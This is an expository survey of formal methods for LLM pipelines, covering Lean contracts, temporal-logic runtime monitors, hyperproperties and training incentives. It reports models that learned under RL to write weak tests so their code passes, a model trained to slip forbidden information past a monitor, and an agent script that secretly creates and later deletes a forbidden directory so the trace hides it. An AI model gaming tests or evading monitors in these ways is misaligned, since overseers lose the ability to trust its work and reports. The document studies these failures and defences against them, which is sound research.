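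A predicate's name can suggest a stronger condition than its definition requires. In a run on a bug in Django, a web framework, the step that verified the fix had to produce `fix_verification_evidence`, which Lean required only to be a non-empty string. The step passed the Lean check, but Layer 3 rejected it because information from outside Lean showed that two tests had still failed.

The test-then-code pipeline would have the same problem. A developer could add "covers the task" as a custom predicate with an English definition. Layer 2 would then confirm that call 1's contract guarantees coverage and that call 2's contract requires it. In layer 3, a judge model would have to assess whether the actual tests cover the task.

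### What LLMExec assumes

Layer 2 needs some assumption about the calls, because no call has happened yet. Wang and colleagues name theirs *LLMExec*. If $\Pi$ is the context before step $v$, then

$$\Pi \models pre_v \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \mathrm{LLM}(v, \Pi) \text{ such that } \Pi' \models post_v.$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there exists", so the assumption is only that the model *can* produce a satisfactory result when the precondition holds. A model that writes thorough tests once in a million replies meets this assumption, so verifying a workflow shows only that it can succeed. Wang and colleagues support the assumption by noting that models typically do well on short tasks, but that is evidence about how often calls succeed, which the formula does not specify.

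The version printed in Lean assumes less about the model but is too strong in another respect. It requires that whenever a step's precondition holds in an environment, some environment satisfies its postcondition. The model is not part of this condition, so the postcondition only has to be possible.

The axiom also applies to every step that anyone can define. The printed definitions allow a developer to define a step with no precondition and the postcondition "false". The axiom then implies that "false" holds in some environment, which is a contradiction, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction. Restricting the axiom to steps with achievable postconditions would remove the contradiction but make the axiom trivially true.

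This flaw does not necessarily affect the published verdicts. In the worked example, the theorem called "semantically sound" states only that layer 2's check returned "true", and such a check can run without the axiom. The theorem shows that the declared contracts are compatible with each other. Lean proves the theorem by running compiled code, so the proof depends on that code's result being correct.

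*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) is stricter. Every certificate comes with a list of the axioms its proof uses, including named assumptions about models or human judgments, and no certificate relies on compiled code in this way. Such a list would show whether a proof used LLMExec, but it would not show that LLMExec is contradictory.

### From "exists" to "for all"

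Changing one word in the assumption changes what a verified workflow guarantees. In the running example, call 1 writes thorough tests half the time, and code passes thorough tests with probability 0.6. A run succeeds if call 1 writes thorough tests and the code passes them.

| Assumption about each call | Conclusion about the workflow | Test-then-code pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A satisfactory reply exists | Some run succeeds | True |
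| Every reply is satisfactory | Every run succeeds | The assumption is false, since half of the tests are weak |
| A reply is satisfactory with probability at least $p$ | A run of $n$ calls succeeds with probability at least $p^n$ | With separate values for the two calls, at least $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ |

The contracts in the last row are measurable, but their bound shrinks as calls are added. The value of $p$ must hold in every context that meets the precondition. An average over a benchmark isn't enough, because failures may cluster on the same hard tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) studies how probabilistic contracts combine when agents' failures may not be independent.

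A Hoare triple is usually a claim about all runs, and such a claim is almost never true of an unchecked model call. The scaffold can make it true by withholding any reply that fails a check. If the pipeline keeps its tests and repeats call 2 until the code passes, every program it returns meets the half of the requirement that concerns passing the tests. At least 50% of returned programs are then guaranteed to solve the task. Adding the guard that tries the tests on a wrong program raises this minimum to 89%. The true figures in the small causal model are higher, at 82% and 96%, because correct code also passes weak tests.

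For actions, the same approach can give guarantees that don't depend on how the model behaves. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) places a gate between an agent and its tools and proves that the execution complies with an active contract whatever sequence of tool calls the agent requests, though the proof still needs assumptions about the system around the gate. *ToolGate* (2026) attaches a Hoare contract to each tool and updates its trusted record of the state only with valid results.

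A contract enforces only what its conditions mention. In a test on a controlled file system, Koomullil's contracts blocked 67% of injected unsafe actions, below the target of 95% but above the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. The contracts blocked no legitimate destructive actions. The log of missed attacks showed which conditions needed extending.

### Do verified workflows perform better?

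Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 40 workflows and their contracts, and discarded those that failed an ordinary format check. For each of two benchmarks, they then randomly chose three workflows that passed layer 2 and three that failed it. They ran these workflows with five models on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, which require fixes to real software, and on 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, which tests understanding of AI papers.

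| Benchmark | Passed layer 2 | Failed layer 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points |
| ELAIP-Bench subset | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points |

These differences are in percentage points, although the paper prints them as percentages. Each is a gain of about a third over the failing workflows. The 95% confidence intervals are 10.00 to 19.60 points and 5.66 to 13.07 points. They come from a paired bootstrap, which probably resampled problems. If so, the intervals don't account for the chance variation from sampling only three workflows for each group.

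The repair experiments are more persuasive evidence that the checker finds real faults, because they change one workflow at a time. After layer 2 detected that the steps of a bug-fixing workflow couldn't see earlier work, the researchers gave them the conversation history. GPT-5.2's score rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. A repaired ELAIP-Bench workflow improved from 22% to 43% with GLM-5.

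That is still indirect evidence for the semantics. LLMExec concerns whether success is possible, and workflows that failed the checks still succeeded on 43% of the software problems. A list of good design habits with no formal logic behind it could produce the same gap in scores. Much of layer 2 resembles such a list. When the researchers removed the predicates about the whole graph, 13 of the 21 failing ELAIP-Bench workflows passed. A direct test would measure how often each call meets its postcondition when its precondition holds, and check whether those rates predict the result of the whole workflow.

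*LeanEvolve*, the other half of the system, rewrites a workflow that passed layer 2 but failed on a particular problem. Layer 3 identifies the step at fault, a model revises its instructions, and the new workflow tries the same problem again. This solved a further 7.47% of the software problems, again in percentage points. (The text gives the starting score as 56.93% and the tables imply 58.27%, but the gain is the same.)

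Some of that gain would come from any second attempt. The feedback could also include results from the benchmark's own tests, as it did for the Django bug. The comparison on ELAIP-Bench is fairer because no test results were available and both methods could revise the workflow. On 20 questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, revision guided by contracts solved about 22%, and revision by a model alone solved 15%.

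### Contracts as a layer around each call

By contrast, *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that checks contracts only at run time. DbC stands for *design by contract*, the practice of writing preconditions and postconditions into ordinary code. A wrapper around each call checks the types and the precondition, requests the output, and then checks the postcondition. If a check fails, the wrapper retries with a new prompt that includes the error message and any earlier ones, up to a fixed number of retries.

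LLMExec assumes that a call can succeed, while this layer measures how often it does. Its success probability is the share of runs in which every check passes. For simplicity, Leoveanu-Condrei approximates this probability by multiplying the pass rates of groups of checks, as if the groups were independent. If three groups each pass 90% of the time, the product is 73%, but the true probability is 90% when the groups always fail together.

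When the retries run out, the wrapper can return the unchecked output or a safe default, so a broken contract never stops the system. Returning unchecked output gives up the main benefit of a contract. In the test-then-code pipeline, call 1 could fail its check on every attempt and still send weak tests to call 2, whose precondition would then be false.

Deployed agents have this weakness too. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a model. STORM, which writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." It rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no". In Gemini CLI, a coding agent, an optional safety check allows the action if the model's verdict is empty or unreadable.

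To find missing checks, Weng and colleagues had model agents derive each call's contract from a description of its purpose, without seeing the code. Human reviewers then corrected the contracts. Although 82% of the calls had checks in code both before and after the request, only 5.3% met their whole contract. The contracts may be demanding, and only 7% of the gaps contributed to a path that an attacker or a model error could exploit. The researchers triggered 38 of the 60 faults behind these exploitable gaps, and enforcing the missing condition in code stopped the original exploit every time.

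Contracts can also serve as training targets. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for each stage whose postcondition holds, as well as for the final outcome. They warn that, because a model judges some of the conditions, an agent could satisfy a requirement for repeated repair attempts by rerunning the same test command. They penalise such patterns and cap the stage reward at half the outcome reward. If "the tests cover the task" were rewarded this way, training would favour tests from call 1 that look thorough to the judge.

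## Temporal logic as a description of permitted runs

Contracts apply to single steps, but many safety rules concern the order of steps over a whole run. A customer service agent must confirm who the user is before it opens an order, and a coding agent must run the tests again after it changes the code. A temporal logic formula expresses such a rule by dividing all possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones.

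The best argument for this approach is that it needs no assumptions about the model. Every run leaves a *trace*, the ordered record of its calls, tool uses and results, regardless of who or what produced the replies. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a runtime check gives a verdict on one execution rather than all of them, but works on systems that nobody can analyse in advance. In practice, these include any pipeline that contains a language model.

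Rules about the order of actions also catch violations in which each action looks harmless on its own. In an example from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a customer asks to return a camera and the agent looks up the order. The order number is valid, and the lookup breaks the shop's policy only because no identity check came before it. A second model, meant to enforce the written policy, allowed the lookup.

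### Two rules on a five-event trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. It usually describes runs that never end, such as those of an operating system. LTLf is the version for finite traces. Its formulas combine *atoms*, which are true or false of a single event, using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators.

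| Operator | Name | True at position $i$ when |
|---|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ | Next | There is a next event, and $\varphi$ holds there |
| $F\varphi$ | Eventually | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ or at some later position |
| $G\varphi$ | Always | $\varphi$ holds at $i$ and at every later position |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | Until | $\psi$ holds at $i$ or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ until then |

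A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first event.

Suppose an agent runs the test-then-code pipeline but then revises code that had already passed. The trace has five events: `tests`, `code`, `pass`, `code`, `fail`. The last event is a second run of the tests, which the new code fails. Consider two rules:

- Rule A, $(\neg code)\ U\ tests$: no code appears until there are tests.
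- Rule B, $G(fail \to F\,pass)$: every failed run is followed, sooner or later, by a passing one.

The formula "$\varphi$ until $\psi$" is easiest to evaluate backwards from the last event. It holds at a position if $\psi$ holds there, or if $\varphi$ holds there and the whole formula holds at the next position.

| Position | Event | Rule A | $F\,pass$ | $fail \to F\,pass$ | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
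| 4 | `fail` | False | False | False | False |
| 3 | `code` | False | False | True | False |
| 2 | `pass` | False | True | True | False |
| 1 | `code` | False | True | True | False |
| 0 | `tests` | True | True | True | False |

Rule A is true at position 0, so the trace satisfies it. A false value at a later position means only that no tests appear after that position. The trace violates Rule B because no pass follows the failure at position 4, which makes "always" false at every position.

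The meaning of a formula can depend on how a tool treats the end of the trace. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) check agents' traces with nuXmv, which is built for infinite runs. They make each trace infinite by adding a final state that repeats forever and contains no events. In LTLf, $G F\,pass$ is true if the last event is a pass. In their encoding it is never true, because no pass can occur in the repeating state. Copying the formula from an LTLf checker into this encoding would therefore change the rule.

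### What a prefix can settle

A monitor reads the trace as it grows. It is justified in stopping a run only if the trace so far is a *bad prefix*, meaning that every possible continuation violates the rule. A trace that starts with `code` is a bad prefix for rule A. Rule B has no bad prefixes, because adding one more passing run to any trace, including the one above, would satisfy it.

| Rule | Earliest point at which a monitor can refute it | Earliest point at which it can confirm it |
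|---|---|---|
| $(\neg code)\ U\ tests$ | When code comes first | When tests come first |
| $G\,\neg edit$ (nobody edits the tests) | The first edit | The end |
| $F\,pass$ | The end | The first pass |
| $G(fail \to F\,pass)$ | The end | The end |

A deadline makes the last two rules easier to enforce. "A pass within three events of any failure" has a bad prefix, namely a failure followed by three events without a pass. Another option is to analyse the agent's program before it runs, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) does, though it notes that other systems of this kind concentrate on runtime checks.

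The monitor can translate each formula into a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as events arrive, so it doesn't have to reread the trace at every event. Rule A needs three states: waiting, satisfied and broken. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses such automata against multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns of a conversation. Six of its ten rules compare adjacent turns. The system holds each reply in a private buffer while the automata advance, so it can check the reply before releasing it.

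### AgentLTL's rules and scores

Plain LTLf can require a search before an answer, but it cannot refer to the values the search returned. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adds variables for this purpose. Each event in its traces records a tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. The formula $\forall x \in D.\ \varphi(x)$ extracts a finite list $D$ from the trace, such as all the numbers a tool produced, and checks $\varphi$ for each item. If the list is empty, the formula holds automatically.

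The paper's example $G(search \to F\,cite)$ should mean that a citation follows every search. But the appendix evaluates the atom "the agent called `cite`" over the whole trace, so it is true at every position if the call occurs anywhere. An agent that cites first and searches afterwards would satisfy the rule. "Always" and "eventually" have no effect on atoms like this, so order has to be expressed with special atoms such as `Before` and `InOrder`. The paper's benchmark uses these special atoms, so its results are evidence about checking order, but provide little evidence about the more complex formulas that the language allows.

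A procedure $P$ is a list of rules $\kappa_i$ with weights $w_i$. If $V$ is the set of rules that a trace $\tau$ breaks, the compliance score is

$$C(\tau, P) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i \in V} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If rule A had weight 4 and rule B weight 3, the five-event trace would score $1 - 3/7 \approx 0.57$. Partial credit is useful in training because the score rises as the model gets closer to following every rule. It is less suitable for a rule that must never be broken, because an agent could skip its only identity check, obey everything else and still score above 0.9.

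The benchmark has 12 templates, each of which fixes a procedure, such as fetching a list, treating odd and even items differently, and adding up the results. Tasks require between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools have names like `tool_a` and do simple arithmetic, so a model can't rely on knowledge of what such tools usually do. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each in three settings:

- In the baseline, the rules only score the finished trace.
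- *Block-and-warn* stops a call that breaks a rule and returns a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, it goes through.
- *Soft-block* also stops the call, but it ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
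| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models, and the average gain across all seven was about 9 points. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Soft-block was the worst setting for three models (four according to the paper's text), because it ended runs that might have recovered. Elkoussy and Perez admit they can't yet predict when enforcement will help.

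Most interventions concerned two kinds of rule, one about the arguments of calls and the other about their overall sequence, with more than 60,000 for each. As printed, neither kind of rule has a bad prefix, because the agent could still make the right calls later. So the online checks are apparently stricter than the formulas used for scoring.

Following the procedure was quite different from getting the right answer. In the baseline, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly with a compliance score of 0.735. Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher on compliance, at 0.874, but answered only 43% correctly. Every model did worst on overall sequence.

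### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates. The score made up half of the reward. The correctness of the answer and the similarity of the trace to a reference solution each made up a quarter.

| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
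|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures absent from training | 7.7% | 46.2% | 0.628 | 0.803 |
| Tool names absent from training | 23.1% | 61.5% | 0.647 | 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% | 57.2% | 0.562 | 0.775 |

On the full benchmark, the trained model did better with far fewer tool calls, averaging 9.1 instead of 50.5. The first two rows suggest that it learned something more general than particular sequences of names, although each of those test sets has only 39 tasks. The improvement can't be attributed to the temporal rules alone, since half of the reward didn't depend on them. Accuracy was still 0% after training on one template, which combines nested loops with branches.

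### Checking an answer against its trace

AgentLTL can also test whether an answer came from the tools or from the model's memory. For a final answer $a$, the *grounding predicate* is

$$\forall e \in ent(a).\ e \in out(\tau).$$

Here $ent(a)$ contains the file paths, identifiers and numbers in the answer, and $out(\tau)$ contains the ones in the tool results. The rule holds if every such item in the answer also appeared in some tool result.

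Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 Python code repositories. Under the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in about half of its runs, but none of those correct answers was grounded. Across all the models, correctness fell from 52% on popular repositories to 24% on unpopular ones, as one would expect if the models were recalling popular code from training. Repository size and complexity may also explain part of the drop.

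A stricter prompt required the models to use only retrieved evidence or refuse. This raised the share of grounded answers, but mostly because the models refused. A refusal names no files or functions, so $ent(a)$ is empty and the rule holds automatically.

The researchers also compared the predicate with a model judge that read the whole trace. The predicate classified 20.9% of answers as grounded and the judge 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6% of traces, only slightly more than the 75.4% expected from two independent checks with those rates.

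The rates Elkoussy and Perez report imply that about 4% of all answers satisfied the judge but failed the predicate, which is more than half of the answers the judge accepted. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judge treats the predicate as necessary but not sufficient. The predicate is precise and repeatable, but it is unclear how well it measures what people mean by a supported answer.

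### Checking a tool call as the model writes it

Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues built for problems like the camera return, also blocks forbidden calls, but it can steer the model towards a permitted one while it is still generating text. Its main kind of rule looks like this:

```
Before(read(file = f1), True, open(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

The agent may read a file only if it opened that file earlier. `True` means that the rule applies to every file. A rule can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current state of a database. The rule for the camera return requires that an earlier identity check succeeded for the customer who owns that order.

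If the model's token probabilities are available, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, one at a time. Agent-C rejects any argument of the wrong type.
2. Agent-C looks up any database values that the rules mention.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks Z3, an automated solver, whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules.
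4. If so, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name, and the model tries again.

For a hosted model that returns only text, Agent-C instead requests a whole new reply, which uses more tokens. With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, this also lowered the share of successful runs from 42% to 37%.

Step 3 checks whether the trace has become a bad prefix. Kamath and colleagues prove that an acceptable trace remains acceptable after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every run that ends normally satisfies all the rules, including those that required some later action. If the model tries to finish while an action is still due, the run ends in an error state.

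The theorem doesn't guarantee that a run will end normally. The solver only looks for a logically possible continuation, which may depend on a tool returning a result it never returns in practice. The theorem also assumes that no other process changes the database between the check and the call. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call, which is the safe choice.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on $\tau$-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The table gives the *safe success rate*, the share of tasks completed without breaking any rule. AgentSpec is an earlier rule-based guard.

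| Model | Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 42.0% | Not tested | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 71.0% | Not tested | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 38.0% | Not tested | 42.8% |

A completed task counts as a failure if the agent broke a rule, so a guard can raise this rate by redirecting the agent before it breaks one. The gains were large for the weaker model and small for the two stronger ones. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C in one row. With Qwen3-32B, the average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

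Every run with Agent-C obeyed every rule. This result is expected from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The adversarial tests are more informative because the researchers listed the harmful actions for each task by hand. In 17 retail tasks where the user pursued a forbidden goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task 29% of the time without a guard and never with Agent-C. The sample is small, however, and the rules covered the policies that these attacks tried to break.

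### Events missing from the trace

According to Kekatos and colleagues, a runtime check typically fails because the trace omits the event that matters, even though the monitor correctly evaluates the trace it receives. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script called `audit.py` during a document-editing task. The script secretly creates a forbidden directory, which a later step deletes. The log shows only that the agent ran an audit script, and the directory is absent from the final state of the computer.

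RAS-Eval adds observations of the environment to the trace. A rule can include an atom such as "this directory exists", which RAS-Eval then checks at every step. Recording the whole state of a computer after each step would be impractical, so RAS-Eval records only what the rules mention and misses everything else.

The choice of atoms also limits what a rule can express. Kekatos and colleagues point out that true-or-false temporal logic can't express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a period, because that requires counting. Limiting a rate requires a richer language or a probabilistic monitor.

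### Looking back from the present

A monitor that checks an agent's action before it happens can use only the events so far. *Past-time* operators, which mirror the operators above, express conditions on those events. $Y\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ held at the previous event, $O\varphi$ that it has held at least once, and $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ ("since") that $\psi$ held at some point and $\varphi$ has held ever since. The rule "authenticate before access" becomes $access \to O\,authenticated$, which the monitor can decide at the moment of access.

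In the test-then-code pipeline, $(\neg code)\ S\ pass$ means that the latest pass still applies, because nobody has changed the code since. On the five-event trace it is true at position 2 and false afterwards. A monitor can update "since" from one event to the next by remembering a single truth value:

$$\varphi\,S\,\psi \;\equiv\; \psi \lor (\varphi \land Y(\varphi\,S\,\psi)).$$

This assumes that the events have a single order. The calls in a factored cognition recipe may run in parallel, so a log may list one before another only because its reply arrived first. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) replaces the single order with a causal one. Each agent's own events are ordered, and sending a message comes before receiving it. Two events are unordered if no chain of these relations connects them.

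The logic adds an operator $@A(\varphi)$, which evaluates $\varphi$ at the latest event of agent $A$ that the deciding agent could know about. In Bollig's example, one agent tests a software patch, a second checks its security, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. Part of the Committer's rule is

$$@TestRunner\big((status \neq failed \land status \neq pending)\ S\ status = passed\big).$$

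The tests must have passed, with no later failure or new round of testing that the Committer could know about. A similar condition applies to the security check, and both results must be for the version the Committer is about to merge.

Suppose the patch passes, a further test then finds a fault, and the message reporting the fault has not yet reached the Committer. A monitor that reads a central log in the order messages were sent would block the merge. The Committer's rule allows the merge because the Committer has not received the message. If a central log exists and the merge can wait, the central monitor is safer. Without a central log, the Committer can't apply a rule that depends on events it can't observe.

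To evaluate such rules, each agent attaches a summary of what it knows to every message it sends. Bollig proves that the value an agent computes at an event equals the formula's meaning there, and checks the theorem in Lean. The merge may still be a mistake, as the example shows. The overhead is low for the code review rule, at less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and 1.2 kilobytes per message. In a different test, raising the number of agents from 2 to 32 increased the data per message from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

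### Rules that compare several runs

Some important properties depend on how runs compare with one another, so they can't be expressed by classifying each run as permitted or forbidden. For example, an assistant may be allowed to share when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If it offers a client Tuesday at ten, whether this leaks anything depends on what it would have offered if Monday's appointment had been a routine meeting instead of a confidential interview.

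Clarkson and Schneider named such requirements *hyperproperties* in 2008, as *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) recounts. An ordinary trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of *sets* of traces, so it judges all of a system's traces together. HyperLTL, an extension of LTL, expresses these properties with variables for whole traces. Secrecy, in the form of noninterference, becomes

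$$\forall \pi\, \forall \pi'.\ \ G(in_\pi = in_{\pi'}) \to G(out_\pi = out_{\pi'}).$$

For any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, if the public inputs are always the same, the public outputs are always the same too. A violation is a pair of finite runs, neither of which has to be wrong by itself.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents, showing that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Any single run is compatible with secrecy, since a system that always behaved that way would leak nothing. If the monitor flagged the run, it would be raising a false alarm against that system. This holds however capable the monitor is, so using a better model as the judge doesn't help.

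Three ways around the theorem remain. First, a developer can tolerate false alarms from a monitor, for example by having it block all messages once the agent has read private data. Labels that spread from a prompt to its reply work this way. Second, a developer can prove secrecy from the scaffold's code, as Garby and colleagues do for the LLMbda calculus. Third, a tester can run the pipeline many times with different secrets and compare the results. Because replies are random, different outputs don't prove a leak, and Pandey and colleagues show that these comparisons give only statistical evidence. Comparing runs event by event also requires aligning them, and agents' runs often differ in length. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) discusses the difficulty of alignment.

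Exhaustive checking is much harder for hyperproperties than for LTL properties, even with a complete model of the system. For finite-state systems, checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which is hard but often manageable in practice. Checking a HyperLTL formula is Tower-complete, according to *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (2026), so in the worst case the computation required grows as a tower of exponentials. The tower's height depends on how often the formula switches between "for all traces" and "there is a trace". *OmegaHyper* (2026) notes that most published benchmarks switch at most once. The noninterference formula above never switches. For pipelines, the greater obstacle is that nobody has a finite-state model of a language model.

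Independence has the same structure as secrecy. To show that one sub-answer in a factored cognition recipe doesn't depend on another, someone has to change the second and see whether the first changes, or show from the code that no text passes between them. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that AgentLTL can't express noninterference between parallel tool calls. Incentives are even further from being expressible, because describing them requires comparing the expected rewards of different choices, which takes probabilities and utilities as well as several runs.

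In the test-then-code pipeline, the rule "tests come before code, and nobody edits them" is

$$\big((\neg code)\ U\ tests\big) \land G\,\neg edit.$$

A run can produce the trace `tests`, `code`, `pass` whether its tests are weak or thorough, and the rule accepts it either way. An atom for "the tests are thorough" would need a judge outside the logic, as the contract on coverage did.

A rule about order can still affect how common weak tests are. As calculated earlier, restarting from call 1 after every failure raises their share among the surviving runs from 50% to 61%, while repeating only call 2 until the code passes leaves it unchanged. The rule $G(fail \to G\,\neg tests)$ forbids new tests after a failure, so only call 2 can be repeated. This removes the selection effect without referring to the quality of the tests. But if training rewards call 1 for passing code, weak tests still raise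 its average reward by 0.35, and the rule does not exclude any run for containing them.

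## Do incentives in the diagram predict what models do?

According to the causal influence diagram, a perfect optimiser would pursue the extra 0.35 for weak tests. Researchers disagree about how closely language models resemble one.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues argue that a trained model acts as if it still maximised the reward from training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect this. Training reinforces a way of thinking more often if it applies in more contexts, and "do whatever earns reward" applies in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough, even when it starts out very rare.

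The other side points out that a deployed model receives no reward, so an accurate diagram of the deployed pipeline has no utility node for it. On this view, the model's behaviour comes from learned dispositions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* locates these dispositions in the high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas. It adds that a reward can only act on behaviour that the model tries during training, so if call 1 never produces a weak test, training can't reinforce one.

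Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes *reward-hacking*, which is taking unintended actions that earn high reward, from *reward-seeking*, which is working out what would earn reward and acting on it. A boat in a racing game that circles to collect points instead of finishing is reward-hacking, but it is not reward-seeking because it has no concept of reward. A model that declines to hard-code test results because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

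Both sides can accept that training produces reward hacking where the diagram contains an incentive for it. They disagree about what the model does later, when it works in a new setting or comes to believe that the grader rewards something else.

### MONA's theorem

The closest test of a diagram's predictions on a two-call pipeline is MONA, which stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts each action to raise the sum of its own reward and all later ones. MONA adjusts action $a_i$ to raise only

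$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what actually follows.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the difference, using the path criterion for instrumental control incentives. Write $s_i$ for the state that action $a_i$ produces. Under ordinary RL, the diagram has a path

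$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

for every later step $j$, so the agent has incentives to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the later rewards are not utilities for this decision, and no utility lies downstream of them. That leaves incentives only on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, but not by preparing a trick for a later step.

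The theorem's claim about MONA is stronger than its claim about the ordinary agent, because a missing path rules out an incentive but a path doesn't guarantee one. The theorem states that the ordinary agent has the incentives, but the proof shows only that its graph admits them.

### The experiment with Gemini

For the experiment behind the running example, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems, using ten random seeds for ordinary RL and ten for MONA.

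Both methods used the rewards described earlier, with a frozen copy of the model scoring the tests from 0 to 1 and a small penalty for long code. They differed only in whether the reward for the code also adjusted the test-writing step.

The reward for tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for code, so the incentive to write tests that the code would pass was large. Under ordinary RL, tests that raised the pass share by more than ten percentage points would have increased the total reward even if their quality score fell from 1 to 0. The models didn't have to accept a lower quality score, because their simple tests were still correct. In some sets, every test had the same expected output.

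The models trained with ordinary RL earned more reward than the MONA models but did worse on the held-out, high-quality tests. Both groups tried the cheating strategy during training, so the MONA models could have learned it but didn't.

Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, so the prompts told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. Farquhar and colleagues believe this instruction affected what the models explored. Without it, ordinary RL still led to weak tests and MONA still didn't, though the model then learned nothing new from MONA.

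In a second experiment, on loan applications, ordinary RL taught the model to slip forbidden information past a monitor, but MONA did not. The cheating returned when the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The diagram predicts this too, because the change adds a path from the action through the outcome to the approval reward.

### Where dispositions come in

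These results are good evidence that a diagram of the training objective predicts which way training pushes a pipeline. They don't show that the models were pursuing reward, because the selection effect described earlier would make weak tests more common even in a model with no concept of reward.

MONA's success probably also depended on learned behavior that the diagram leaves out. Call 1 had no incentive to write thorough tests either, so Gemini presumably wrote reasonable ones because of its earlier training. A model that already tended to write weak tests would have had no incentive to change.

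Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive RL creates for multi-step cheating, but that a model may still cheat if, for example, its developers have given it a character that leads it to. They also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can therefore happen to follow a strategy whose reward comes later, so there is no simple proof that MONA excludes such strategies.

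In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning the forbidden information openly, but it still didn't do so. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned more reward.

Training can even spread traits that earn nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait after one round of selection is

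$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

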